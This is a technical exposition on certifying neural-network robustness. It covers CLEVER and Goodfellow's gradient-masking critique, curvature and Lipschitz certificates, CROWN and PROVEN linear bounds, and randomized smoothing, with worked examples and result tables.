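The sampling has a further weakness in high dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a uniformly drawn point falls within 4.9 of the centre is about 10⁻²⁷. CLEVER therefore measures slopes about 5 away from the image, even though its scores on the CIFAR-10 networks were mostly well below 1. All 512,000 samples could miss a steep region close to the image.

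### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He supported this with a construction that makes any network appear robust when measured by CLEVER.

An ordinary, fragile network can be modified to round each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before processing it. The rounded value is a step function of the original, with 255 steps. Ordinary 8-bit images already consist of multiples of 1/255, so the modified network classifies them exactly as before. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, and a randomly drawn point has probability zero of landing on an edge, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore returns the maximum score, 5, as it would for a constant network.

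Rounding does not make the network harder to fool. Suppose the network behind the staircase is linear with m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4, and that the gradient has the same size in all 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every pixel value by 3/255 against the gradient gives a perturbation of length 0.65. Rounding does not change the shifted values, because they are still multiples of 1/255. The margin falls by 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, which is more than m, so the label changes. The score of 5 therefore overstates the safe distance at least sevenfold.

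CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it excludes this staircase, which has jumps. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. A ramp that occupies a fraction s of each step has to climb the step's full height within that fraction, so its slope is 1/s. Narrowing the ramps increases the true Lipschitz constant and makes a random sample less likely to land on a ramp. The estimate can thus be wrong by any factor, even for functions that satisfy all the theory's assumptions.

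For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because a single sampled coordinate on a ramp reveals a huge slope. CLEVER samples 512,000 points with 3,072 coordinates each, or about 1.6 billion values. Keeping the chance of any of them landing on a ramp to 1 percent requires s to be about 6 × 10⁻¹². A ramp that narrow is narrower than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so on most hardware it would be a jump again.

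Goodfellow also argues that a digital computer stores numbers with finite precision, so any function it evaluates either is constant or changes in jumps. The jumps are usually harmless, but a strongly saturated sigmoid unit (one whose S-shaped response has flattened out) can have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The unit then acts like the staircase, although nobody designed it to. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. Gradient masking is the general name for gradients that are small or uninformative while larger steps still change the output.

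### What the reply repairs

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), by the CLEVER team, replies that the score is intended for a network's own designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. Rounding barely changes the image, so the program can apply it when computing the class scores but treat the rounded image as the input when computing the gradient. CLEVER then samples the slopes of the network that follows the rounding step.

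They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients, rounding to three bits per colour and JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average CLEVER score was 0.36 without a transformation, 0.26 with rounding and 0.28 with compression. Neither transformation produced a falsely high score. They add that CLEVER uses the network's logits rather than its softmax probabilities, which avoids one common source of saturation.

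The reply deals with the staircase if the evaluator knows it is there, and a proof is then possible too. Rounding up moves each coordinate by less than 1/255, so it moves a 3,072-number image by less than 0.22 in Euclidean distance. If the network behind the staircase is provably safe within 0.5 of an 8-bit image, the complete network is safe within 0.28. But this requires a proved radius for the inner network, and CLEVER only estimates one. Goodfellow's objection to estimates still applies, and it applies to ordinary networks too. Up to a quarter of the scores were too high on Inception-v3, a standard pretrained model with no staircase.

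### The curvature certificate

The slope certificate uses the gradient at x only as one of many in the ball. A limit on curvature makes better use of it. Suppose the Hessian H of the margin, its matrix of second derivatives, has no eigenvalue larger than K in absolute value at any point of the region. Taylor's theorem gives

m(x + δ) = m + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(z)δ

for some point z on the line between x and x + δ. The first two terms are the linear model, and the last one is the remainder, whose size is at most ½K‖δ‖². In the worst case the perturbation points against the gradient and the curvature also lowers the margin, so

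m(x + δ) ≥ m − ‖g‖‖δ‖ − ½K‖δ‖².

The right-hand side reaches zero when ‖δ‖ equals

r = (−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Km)) / K,

and the prediction is safe at all smaller distances. If the limit K holds only inside a ball, the radius of that ball caps r. Weng and colleagues prove this formula in their reply to Goodfellow, although they again estimate K by sampling when they apply it, so their "second-order CLEVER" is no more a certificate than the original.

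The same K also gives a slope certificate, because the gradient at distance R from x has norm at most ‖g‖ + KR.

| Curvature limit K | Radius from the slope certificate | Radius from the curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The curvature certificate is always larger than the slope certificate when K is positive. The slope certificate assumes the steepest possible gradient over the whole distance, whereas the curvature certificate allows the gradient to grow gradually from its known value at x. The radius r is close to the linear estimate m/‖g‖ when K is small and to √(2m/K) when K is very large, in which case the gradient at x has little effect.

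A limit on K can also certify robustness to noise, but K must be much smaller. At σ = 0.25, the remainder can lower the margin by up to about 96K. At K = 0.01 the margin can fall to 1.04, as in the earlier example of curvature that lowers the margin, so the proved survival probability is only about 0.85. The certified radius at the same K is 0.4997, almost the same as the linear model's 0.5. The noise certificate weakens much faster because the remainder grows with the square of the distance, and typical noise vectors are far longer than the distance to the boundary. Once K exceeds 0.021, the proved survival probability falls below one half, which makes the noise certificate useless, although K = 1 still certifies a radius of 0.47 against worst-case perturbations.

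### Bounding curvature from the weights

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to prove a limit K on the curvature of a deep network. The simplest case is a score w·σ(uᵀx) from one hidden unit with activation function σ. The score's Hessian is w·σ″(uᵀx)·uuᵀ, so its curvature is at most |w|h‖u‖², where h is the largest absolute value of σ″. For a sigmoid, h is about 0.096.

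In a deeper network, every hidden layer contributes a term of this form. The Jacobian from the input to that layer replaces u, and the derivatives of the score with respect to the layer's outputs replace w. Singla and Feizi bound each Jacobian by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices and the largest slopes of the activation functions between the input and that layer. They bound the derivatives with similar products of absolute weights. The resulting K depends only on the weights, so it is valid for every input and is quick to compute. For two-layer networks, they use a tighter calculation that treats the hidden units separately.

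The product of the layers' norms is tight only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. This is rarely true, so the product is usually too large, and the excess multiplies with every layer. The curvature formula also squares the Jacobian's norm. Singla and Feizi measured how loose K is by comparing it with the largest curvature they observed on MNIST test images. The networks in the table have sigmoid units and were trained adversarially, with or without a penalty on K.

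| Layers | Penalty on K | Observed curvature | Proved K | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 7.2 | 72 | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| 2 | yes | 2.8 | 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| 3 | no | 19 | 3,295 | 98.5% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 2.0 | 8.7 | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| 4 | no | 87 | 343,582 | 98.2% | 0% |
| 4 | yes | 1.7 | 10.2 | 97.8% | 93.4% |

Without the penalty, the proved curvature limit for the four-layer network is almost 4,000 times the observed curvature. With the margin and gradient of the running example, a K of 87 would give a certified radius of 0.17, and a K of 343,582 only 0.003. An attack within radius 0.5 failed on 83 percent of the test images, so the four-layer network was not especially fragile. Its certified accuracy is zero mainly because K is a loose bound. The penalty reduces both the actual curvature and the gap between the observed and proved values, and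 it lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Their certificate also improves on the closed formula by using gradients away from x. The true distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest δ with m(x + δ) = 0. For any positive number η, consider the minimum over all δ of

½‖δ‖² + η m(x + δ).

This minimum is at most half the squared distance to the boundary, because the second term is zero at the nearest boundary point. Every η therefore gives a proved lower bound on the distance, provided that the program finds the true minimum. The first term has curvature 1 in every direction, and the second can reduce it by at most ηK. So when η is at most 1/K, the expression is convex and simple descent reaches its minimum. The program searches for the best η in that range.

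If the minimizing point lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest point at which the label changes, and the certificate is exact. When Singla and Feizi trained networks with a stronger penalty, this held for 44 percent of MNIST test images in two-layer networks and 20 percent in four-layer networks. It almost never held without the penalty.

At a radius of 1.58, the curvature-based method certified 70, 58 and 53 percent of MNIST images for networks with two, three and four layers, respectively. The best competing methods, which train networks against bounds on each unit's range of values, certified about 45 percent. The main comparisons cover only small problems, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because they use fully connected networks, which perform poorly on CIFAR-10. The method also requires smooth activation functions. A ReLU network has no curvature inside an activation region, but its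 slope changes abruptly at the region's edge, so no finite K can bound its curvature.

Singla and Feizi gained less from restricting K to a neighbourhood of the image than Hein and Andriushchenko had gained from using local slopes. For a two-layer network with ordinary training, the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi found no significant gain.

### Networks with a known slope limit

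By 2026, the most successful work on proved slope bounds had moved from analysing finished networks to building networks whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has constant 1, the network's constant is at most 1. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so m/√2 is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues emphasize that computing this radius takes only one run of the network.

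This certificate requires only the margin m at x and the Lipschitz constant that the design guarantees, so it does not use the input Jacobian or the linear model. The gradient at x can still show how conservative the certificate is. If the norm of the margin's gradient is much smaller than √2 near the image, the true boundary is farther away than the certified radius m/√2.

It is hard to keep the constant at 1 without making the network too insensitive to classify well. A common solution is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector but preserve its length. An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, which destroys its orthogonality. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) multiply the matrix by a small rotation instead. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with operations that shift some of the features by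 one position. They prove that on a single channel, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The savings allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had fewer than 100 million. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) at radii of 36/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14 and 0.42.

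| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, BRONet, extra generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

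On CIFAR-10, the loss in accuracy has become small. The largest LipNeXt model reaches 92.7 percent, close to the 94 percent of the ordinary ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues used, but LipNeXt needs 512 million parameters and artificially generated training images. On ImageNet, the loss is still large. LipNeXt reaches 57.0 percent with two billion parameters, whereas MobileNet, a compact network that Weng and colleagues tested in 2018, reaches 70.6 percent. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4 percent of ImageNet images, up from 14.2 percent for an earlier model, but its accuracy falls to 41.0 percent. Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising as they widened the network, but making it deeper than 64 layers did not raise it further.

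Tighter local bounds would avoid this loss of accuracy, since they apply to networks that already exist. However, no bound can certify a radius larger than the true distance to the boundary, and in ordinary networks that distance is often tiny. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary ResNet-56 classifies with a margin of 10.2, although the boundary is about 0.07 away. A network with a built-in slope limit certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image, which even a perfect local bound on the ResNet could not have matched. Computation is another obstacle, because deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is safe within a given radius is NP-complete. Practical verifiers therefore solve an easier problem, for example by enclosing the scores between two linear functions.

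Slope certificates remain largely unavailable for transformers. An attention layer uses its input to compute the weights it applies to that same input, so its output can change at an unlimited rate, which means the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, even among designs that modify attention to limit its slope.

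The software must also compute a built-in limit correctly. Many programs compute the norm of a weight matrix with the power method, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The result approaches the true norm from below, so if the program stops early, the Lipschitz constant comes out too small and the certified radius too large. More iterations reduce this error, which is a smaller version of CLEVER's, but do not turn the result into an upper bound. Singla and Feizi used 25 iterations of the same method for the norms in their curvature limit.

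Such errors have produced false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certification program and found exploitable flaws in an earlier, widely cited implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Gram iteration avoids the problem with the power method by approaching the norm from above. Rounding errors need separate treatment. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, approximates its rotations and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the training data, so its guarantee also depends on the precision of those calculations.

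## Bounding noisy scores between two linear functions

Away from the clean input, the linear model can overestimate or underestimate the margin. Two linear functions can instead bound the margin throughout a stated region, one from below and one from above. Neither has to equal the margin at the clean input. The lower function matters most for a certificate, because the margin is positive wherever the lower function is positive in that region. Like the linear model, the lower function has an exactly Gaussian distribution under Gaussian noise.

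### Two lines around one ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used way to compute such bounds, called CROWN. It starts with a single unit. Suppose the number y entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If this interval does not cross zero, one line describes the unit exactly. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is undecided and needs two lines. The upper one joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval,

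u(y − l)/(u − l),

and the lower one can be any line ay with a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. For an interval from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75y + 0.75 and the lower line is y.

The lower line is often the linear model. When the interval is centred on the clean value of y, as it is in the first hidden layer, CROWN's rule picks the tangent at that value. A ReLU's graph never lies below its tangents, so the linear model can only underestimate such a unit's output. If the unit's output lowers the predicted class's margin, underestimating it overstates the margin, and CROWN uses the upper line for those units.

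To bound a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For the lower bound, it replaces each positively weighted unit with its lower line and each negatively weighted unit with its upper line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the substitution until it reaches the input. A unit's lines depend on the interval its input can fall in, so CROWN first computes these intervals by applying the same procedure to every hidden unit, one layer at a time.

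A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the result. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the perturbations of the inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

1 + ReLU(1 + 2δ₁) − 2 ReLU(−1 + 2δ₂).

The clean margin is 2. The first unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its lower line is y. The second unit's input ranges from −3 to 1, so its upper line is 0.25y + 0.75. Substituting both gives the lower bound

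1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂.

The linear model is 2 + 2δ₁, with no δ₂ term because the second unit is off at the clean input. Over the whole region, the minimum is 0 for the linear model, −1 for the true margin and −2 for the lower bound. The linear model therefore overstates the worst-case margin by 1 here, and the bound understates it by 1.

### From bounds to a probability

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies these bounds to random noise. Suppose the linear lower bound on the margin has value m_L at the clean input and slope vector a. The margin is positive whenever this bound is, so the survival probability is at least the probability that the bound is positive. For Gaussian noise, that probability is Φ(m_L/(σ‖a‖)), the two-class formula with m_L and a in place of m and g.

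The formula needs a correction, because the lines are valid only inside the region and Gaussian noise can leave any bounded region. If q is the probability that it does, the proved statement is

P(survival) ≥ Φ(m_L/(σ‖a‖)) − q.

In the two-unit network at σ = 0.25, each input leaves its range when the noise exceeds four standard deviations, so q is about 0.0001. The lower bound has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.56, which proves a survival probability of at least 0.963. The true failure rate is about 1 in 7,200. The linear model predicts 1 in 32,000, and the certificate gives an upper bound of 1 in 27. The certificate is much further from the true rate, but only the certificate is guaranteed not to understate it.

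In their Gaussian experiments, Weng and colleagues omit q. They limit σ so that each pixel stays inside its range 99.7 percent of the time, and they treat the linear bounds as valid everywhere. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the chance that independent noise keeps all of them within three standard deviations is only about 12 percent. The correct q is therefore about 0.88, which leaves no useful guarantee. A region that extends 5.3 standard deviations in each pixel reduces q to 0.0001, but if the region's size is fixed, σ must be 43 percent smaller.

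Their main results avoid this problem by using bounded noise, which shifts each pixel independently by a random amount of at most ε in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded random variables, then gives

P(survival) ≥ 1 − exp(−m_L²/(2ε²‖a‖²)).

The table shows the largest ε they could certify, averaged over ten images, for ReLU networks with CROWN's lines.

| Dataset and network | All perturbations | 99.99% of noise | Gain |
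|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

A larger ε widens every unit's interval, which loosens the lines and lowers m_L. If the lines stayed fixed as ε grew, the gain could be much larger. Certifying all perturbations requires m_L to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, whereas certifying 99.99 percent of the noise requires it to exceed only 4.3ε‖a‖. For 784 equal slopes, the sum is 28‖a‖, so ε could grow 6.5-fold if the lines were fixed. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, however, reducing the required survival probability from 99.99 to 5 percent raises the certified ε only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The lower bound at the clean image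 is nearly zero by then, so the looseness of the lines limits ε far more than the noise does.

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.0026 is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Uniform noise of that size has a standard deviation of 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the σ = 0.25 in the running example.

### A failure budget spread over 3,200 units

Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, account for the unbounded Gaussian noise more carefully. Their network, DeepGOF-1, is part of a statistical test that checks whether a clinical risk model fits its data. It takes a grid of 36 numbers and returns a score, which counts as evidence of misfit if it exceeds a threshold. They model the grid as a fixed pattern of misfit multiplied by a strength t, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The certificate must prove that the score exceeds the threshold at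 least 95 percent of the time.

Every bound that CROWN computes for a unit is a linear function of the noise, so its distribution is exactly Gaussian. The method extends each unit's interval to 4.47 of its own standard deviations, which makes the intervals much narrower than drawing a box around the input would. For a first-layer unit that weights all 36 inputs equally, a box with the same total failure probability would give an interval more than four times as wide, because it allows all the inputs to reach their worst values together.

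Each end of an interval has about a 3.9 in a million chance of failing. The network has 3,200 units that need intervals, and therefore 6,400 ends, so the chance that any interval fails is at most 6,400 times that, or 2.5 percent. The other half of the 5 percent budget covers the chance that the final lower bound falls below the threshold even though all the intervals hold.

The calculation can be refined by counting only the statements on which the final bound relies. A lower line of 0 or y is valid for every y, so an undecided unit that enters the calculation only through its lower line adds nothing to the count. An undecided unit that enters through its upper line needs both ends of its interval, and a unit treated as always on or always off needs only one. In the two-unit network above, this removes δ₁ from the count and halves q.

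The refinement reduced the signal strength needed for a proof by 4 to 6 percent. The certificate still required 19 to 52 times the sample size that sufficed in simulation, depending on the pattern. Sample size grows with the square of the signal strength t in this model, so the certificate required a signal 4.4 to 7.2 times as strong as the one that sufficed in simulation.

Most of this excess comes from the lines. In 200,000 simulated draws per pattern, the statements in use failed about 0.5 percent of the time, while the certificate allowed for 4.5 to 4.8 percent, but this tenfold overestimate changes the width of a Gaussian interval only modestly. The larger problem is that over 2,000 of the 3,200 units were undecided at the relevant signal strengths. Ebrahim and colleagues tried tighter lines and more accurate intervals, but every variant still needed at least about ten times the true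 sample size. A certificate based on sampled noise needed only 1.02 to 1.03 times the true sample size on the same network.

### Bounds on the whole noise distribution

Two classical inequalities bound the noisy margin without bounding individual units. Each replaces a local quantity in the linear model with one that accounts for the entire noise distribution.

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality concerns the variance. The linear model predicts a variance of σ²‖g‖², and the inequality states that

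Var[m(x + ε)] ≤ σ² E[‖∇m(x + ε)‖²].

The upper bound uses the average squared slope under the noise instead of the squared slope at the clean input. One proof writes the margin as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian noise. If the terms of degree k contribute variance v_k, the margin's variance is the sum of v_k over k ≥ 1, and the upper bound is the sum of k·v_k. The two are equal only if the margin is linear. The degree-one term, v_1, is a lower bound on the variance. It equals σ² times the squared length of the average gradient, which is the slope of the linear MMSE estimator. A large gap between the two bounds shows that the margin is far from linear at the scale of the noise.

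The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of the margin but not its mean, and a survival guarantee needs both. In the earlier example with a curvature of −0.005 in every direction, the variance bound is 1.001, almost the same as the linear model's value of 1, but the average margin is only 1.04. With these values, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only a mean and a variance, limits the failure probability to 0.48, although the true value is 0.15. Even for an exactly linear margin with mean 2 and variance 1, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.023.

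Gaussian isoperimetry gives a sharper result. It turns the linear formula into a theorem after two substitutions. Let M be the median margin over noisy copies, and let L be a global Lipschitz constant of the margin. Then

P(survival) ≥ Φ(M/(σL)).

The proof uses the set of inputs whose margin is at least M, which contains at least half of the noisy copies. Every input closer than M/L to this set has a positive margin, because the margin cannot fall by M over so short a distance. By the isoperimetric inequality, among all sets containing half of the noise, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance. Expanding such a half-space by M/L brings its probability to exactly Φ(M/(σL)), so expanding any other set that contains at least half of the noise by M/L brings its probability to at least that value.

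The theorem covers several rivals at once if M is the median of the smallest margin, since the smallest of several functions with slope at most L also has slope at most L. Unlike the linear formula, it accounts for the shift that curvature causes, through M, and for slopes away from the input, through L. In the running example, if M is 1.04 and L is 5, the proved lower bound on the survival probability is 0.80, while the linear estimate is 0.977.

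The theorem requires a proved L, from the slope-bounding methods described earlier, and a lower bound on the median, which in practice comes from sampling. The guarantee is weak when L is loose. For DeepGOF-1, Ebrahim and colleagues proved a Lipschitz constant of 1,736, about 450 times the steepest slope they found (3.82) in 240,000 sampled inputs and a gradient-based search. If L were that loose in the running example, the guarantee would fall from 0.977 to 0.502, barely above the one half that a positive median already implies. A network with a built-in slope limit of √2, by contrast, needs a median margin of only 0.71 to guarantee 0.977 at σ = 0.25.

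### Depth, width and noise level

Linear bounds loosen because every undecided ReLU adds an over-approximation, and these compound from layer to layer (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*). If an undecided unit's interval runs from −r to r, its upper line passes r/2 above the ReLU at zero. This gap widens the intervals in the next layer, which makes more of its units undecided and increases their gaps.

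The bounds also get looser as layers get wider, because they allow all the gaps in a layer to add up in the same direction. With n units of similar weight, the total gap grows as n, whereas errors with random signs would grow roughly as √n. More noise widens each unit's interval and makes more of the intervals contain zero, so the total gap grows faster than σ.

Better lines recover part of the loss. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) compared CROWN with linear programming, which optimizes the bounds for each unit but requires more computation. On networks with 20 units per layer, the radius certified by linear programming was larger than CROWN's by 12 percent with 4 layers, 21 percent with 8 and 37 percent with 12.

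CROWN's certified radii are much smaller than the length of ordinary noise vectors. Zhang and colleagues certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.51 for a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, 0.23 for a four-layer one, and 0.075 for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. A noise vector at σ = 0.25 is about 185 times as long as the CIFAR-10 radius.

A more powerful remedy is to split the undecided units. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the noise into cases where a chosen unit is on and cases where it is off. The unit is exactly linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. The method then adds up the probabilities of the cases. With enough splits, it can decide certification for any ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each split. It estimates the case probabilities by sampling, so the certificates are not certain, but nearly all hold with a confidence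 above 99.99 percent.

They gave each method two minutes to determine whether the survival probability under small Gaussian noise was at least 95 percent. PROVEN's code was not public, so they wrote their own version. The table shows the share of images for which each method reached an answer, using the better of two splitting strategies.

| Dataset and hidden layers | PROVEN | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
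| MNIST, 2 of 256 units | 70% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 of 256 units | 17% | 97% |
| MNIST, 2 of 1,024 units | 67% | 100% |
| MNIST, 6 of 1,024 units | 20% | 93% |
| MNIST, 10 of 1,024 units | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional, 32 channels | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional, 32 channels | 3% | 33% |

PROVEN needed at most 0.05 seconds per image on these networks, so accuracy limits it well before running time does. Splitting raises the network size limit to roughly ten thousand units. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark from the 2025 neural network verification competition, which includes residual networks, PROVEN settled 49 percent of the cases, and splitting raised this to 57 percent.

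Splitting the input space instead of the units works well only when the network has few inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with 5 inputs, input splitting settled 92 percent of the cases, compared with 48 percent for unit splitting. On CIFAR-100, it settled only 7 percent. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) attributes this weakness to computation that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

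Another way to tighten the bounds is to let them hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates each unit's interval from random samples before choosing the linear bounds, which makes the intervals much narrower.

The largest networks in this line of work are transformers, and their error bounds are only partly proved. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) linearize a stack of transformer layers with the Jacobian at the input and add a term for the remainder. They apply this to GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters, for perturbations mostly far smaller than the distance to the nearest other word. Beyond the first layer, they estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or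 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled remainder, like CLEVER's sampled slope, can be too small. They also prove a limit on the remainder, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

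## The view that sampling should replace any local model

CLEVER and the transformer certificates use sampling to estimate a maximum, and a finite sample can miss the point where the maximum occurs. Estimating a probability is safer because the share of noisy copies that receive a given label has a known error distribution, whatever network produced the labels. Counting those copies is therefore enough to bound the true probability. Randomized smoothing relies only on probabilities of this kind.

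### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier assigns to x the class that f returns most often when x receives Gaussian noise. Call that class t, and let p be the top-class probability, the chance that f returns t on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns t at every input closer to x than

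R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the running example, p = 0.977 and σ = 0.25 give R = 0.5. The linear formula gives the same distance, but here the base classifier can have any curvature. The formula for R also does not include the dimension d, whereas the corrected error bound for the Taylor estimator grows in proportion to d.

Two other groups had already proved guarantees for the same voting procedure, one with tools from differential privacy and the other with information theory, but their radii were smaller. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that anyone can prove from p alone.

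Their general theorem also uses an upper limit q on the probability of every other class:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Setting q = 1 − p gives the two-class form. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this form certifies nothing when p is one half or less, while the general form can still certify a radius. For example, if the top class has probability 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.2, the general form gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25.

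### Why a linear classifier is the worst case

The proof bounds how far the probability of class t can fall when the input moves by a perturbation δ of length s, given only that the base classifier's probability of class t is p around x. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument that reduces this problem to one dimension.

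Let z be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of δ, measured from x. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ leaves its distribution in all other directions unchanged, so only the share of class t at each position z matters. At position z, the density of the shifted noise is

exp(sz/σ² − s²/(2σ²))

times the density of the original noise. This factor increases with z. The base classifier that loses the most therefore assigns t to every position below some cutoff, where the factor is smallest, and another class to every position above it. For the probability around x to equal p, the cutoff has to be at σΦ⁻¹(p). The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

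After the shift, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − s from the centre of the noise, so the probability of class t is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

Every other base classifier with the same p has at least this probability of returning t. This probability stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the theorem. In the running example, a shift of 0.3 can lower the top-class probability from 0.977 to 0.788 but no further.

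The radius R is tight because the smoothed version of the same linear classifier changes class just beyond it. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and R is the exact distance to its boundary. For other base classifiers, R can be smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. Suppose the base classifier has two flat boundaries on opposite sides of x, and half of the 2.3 percent of noisy copies that receive a wrong label lie beyond each. Both boundaries are then 0.57 from x, and so is the smoothed classifier's boundary, but the theorem certifies only 0.5.

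The Taylor estimator assumes that the network is linear and may overstate the network's robustness if it is not. In the smoothing theorem, a linear boundary is instead the worst case, so curvature in the base classifier can only make the certificate more conservative.

### A slope limit for any base classifier

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the bound on the shifted probability and multiplying by σ gives

σΦ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖.

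The same inequality holds with x and x + δ exchanged, so σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most the distance between the two inputs and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Smoothing achieves this known constant by adding noise, without restricting the base network, whereas networks such as LipNeXt achieve one by restricting every layer.

The slope limit holds because p is a true Gaussian average. The proof compares one fixed base classifier under two overlapping noise distributions, and the overlap limits how much the two averages can differ. The values of a formula that only approximates p may differ by any amount between neighbouring inputs. Inserting an approximate p into σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a certificate only if there is a proof that the approximation does not exceed the true value. This condition becomes important when a linearized model replaces the samples.

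### From counts to a certified radius

No formula gives the exact p for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most common class, t.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the label t.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
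4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, insert it into σΦ⁻¹(p) and report the class and the radius.

The second set of copies has to be fresh because the first set determined which class to count. If that class was the most common in the first set partly by luck, its count there would be inflated.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose k of n copies receive the label t. For each possible p, the binomial distribution gives the probability that k or more copies receive this label. The bound is the smallest p for which this probability reaches α, since any lower p would make the observed count too unlikely.

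For the running example, the table shows how the certified radius approaches 0.5 as the number of copies grows.

| Noisy copies | Labelled t | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 977 | 0.958 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 9,772 | 0.972 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 97,725 | 0.976 | 0.49 |

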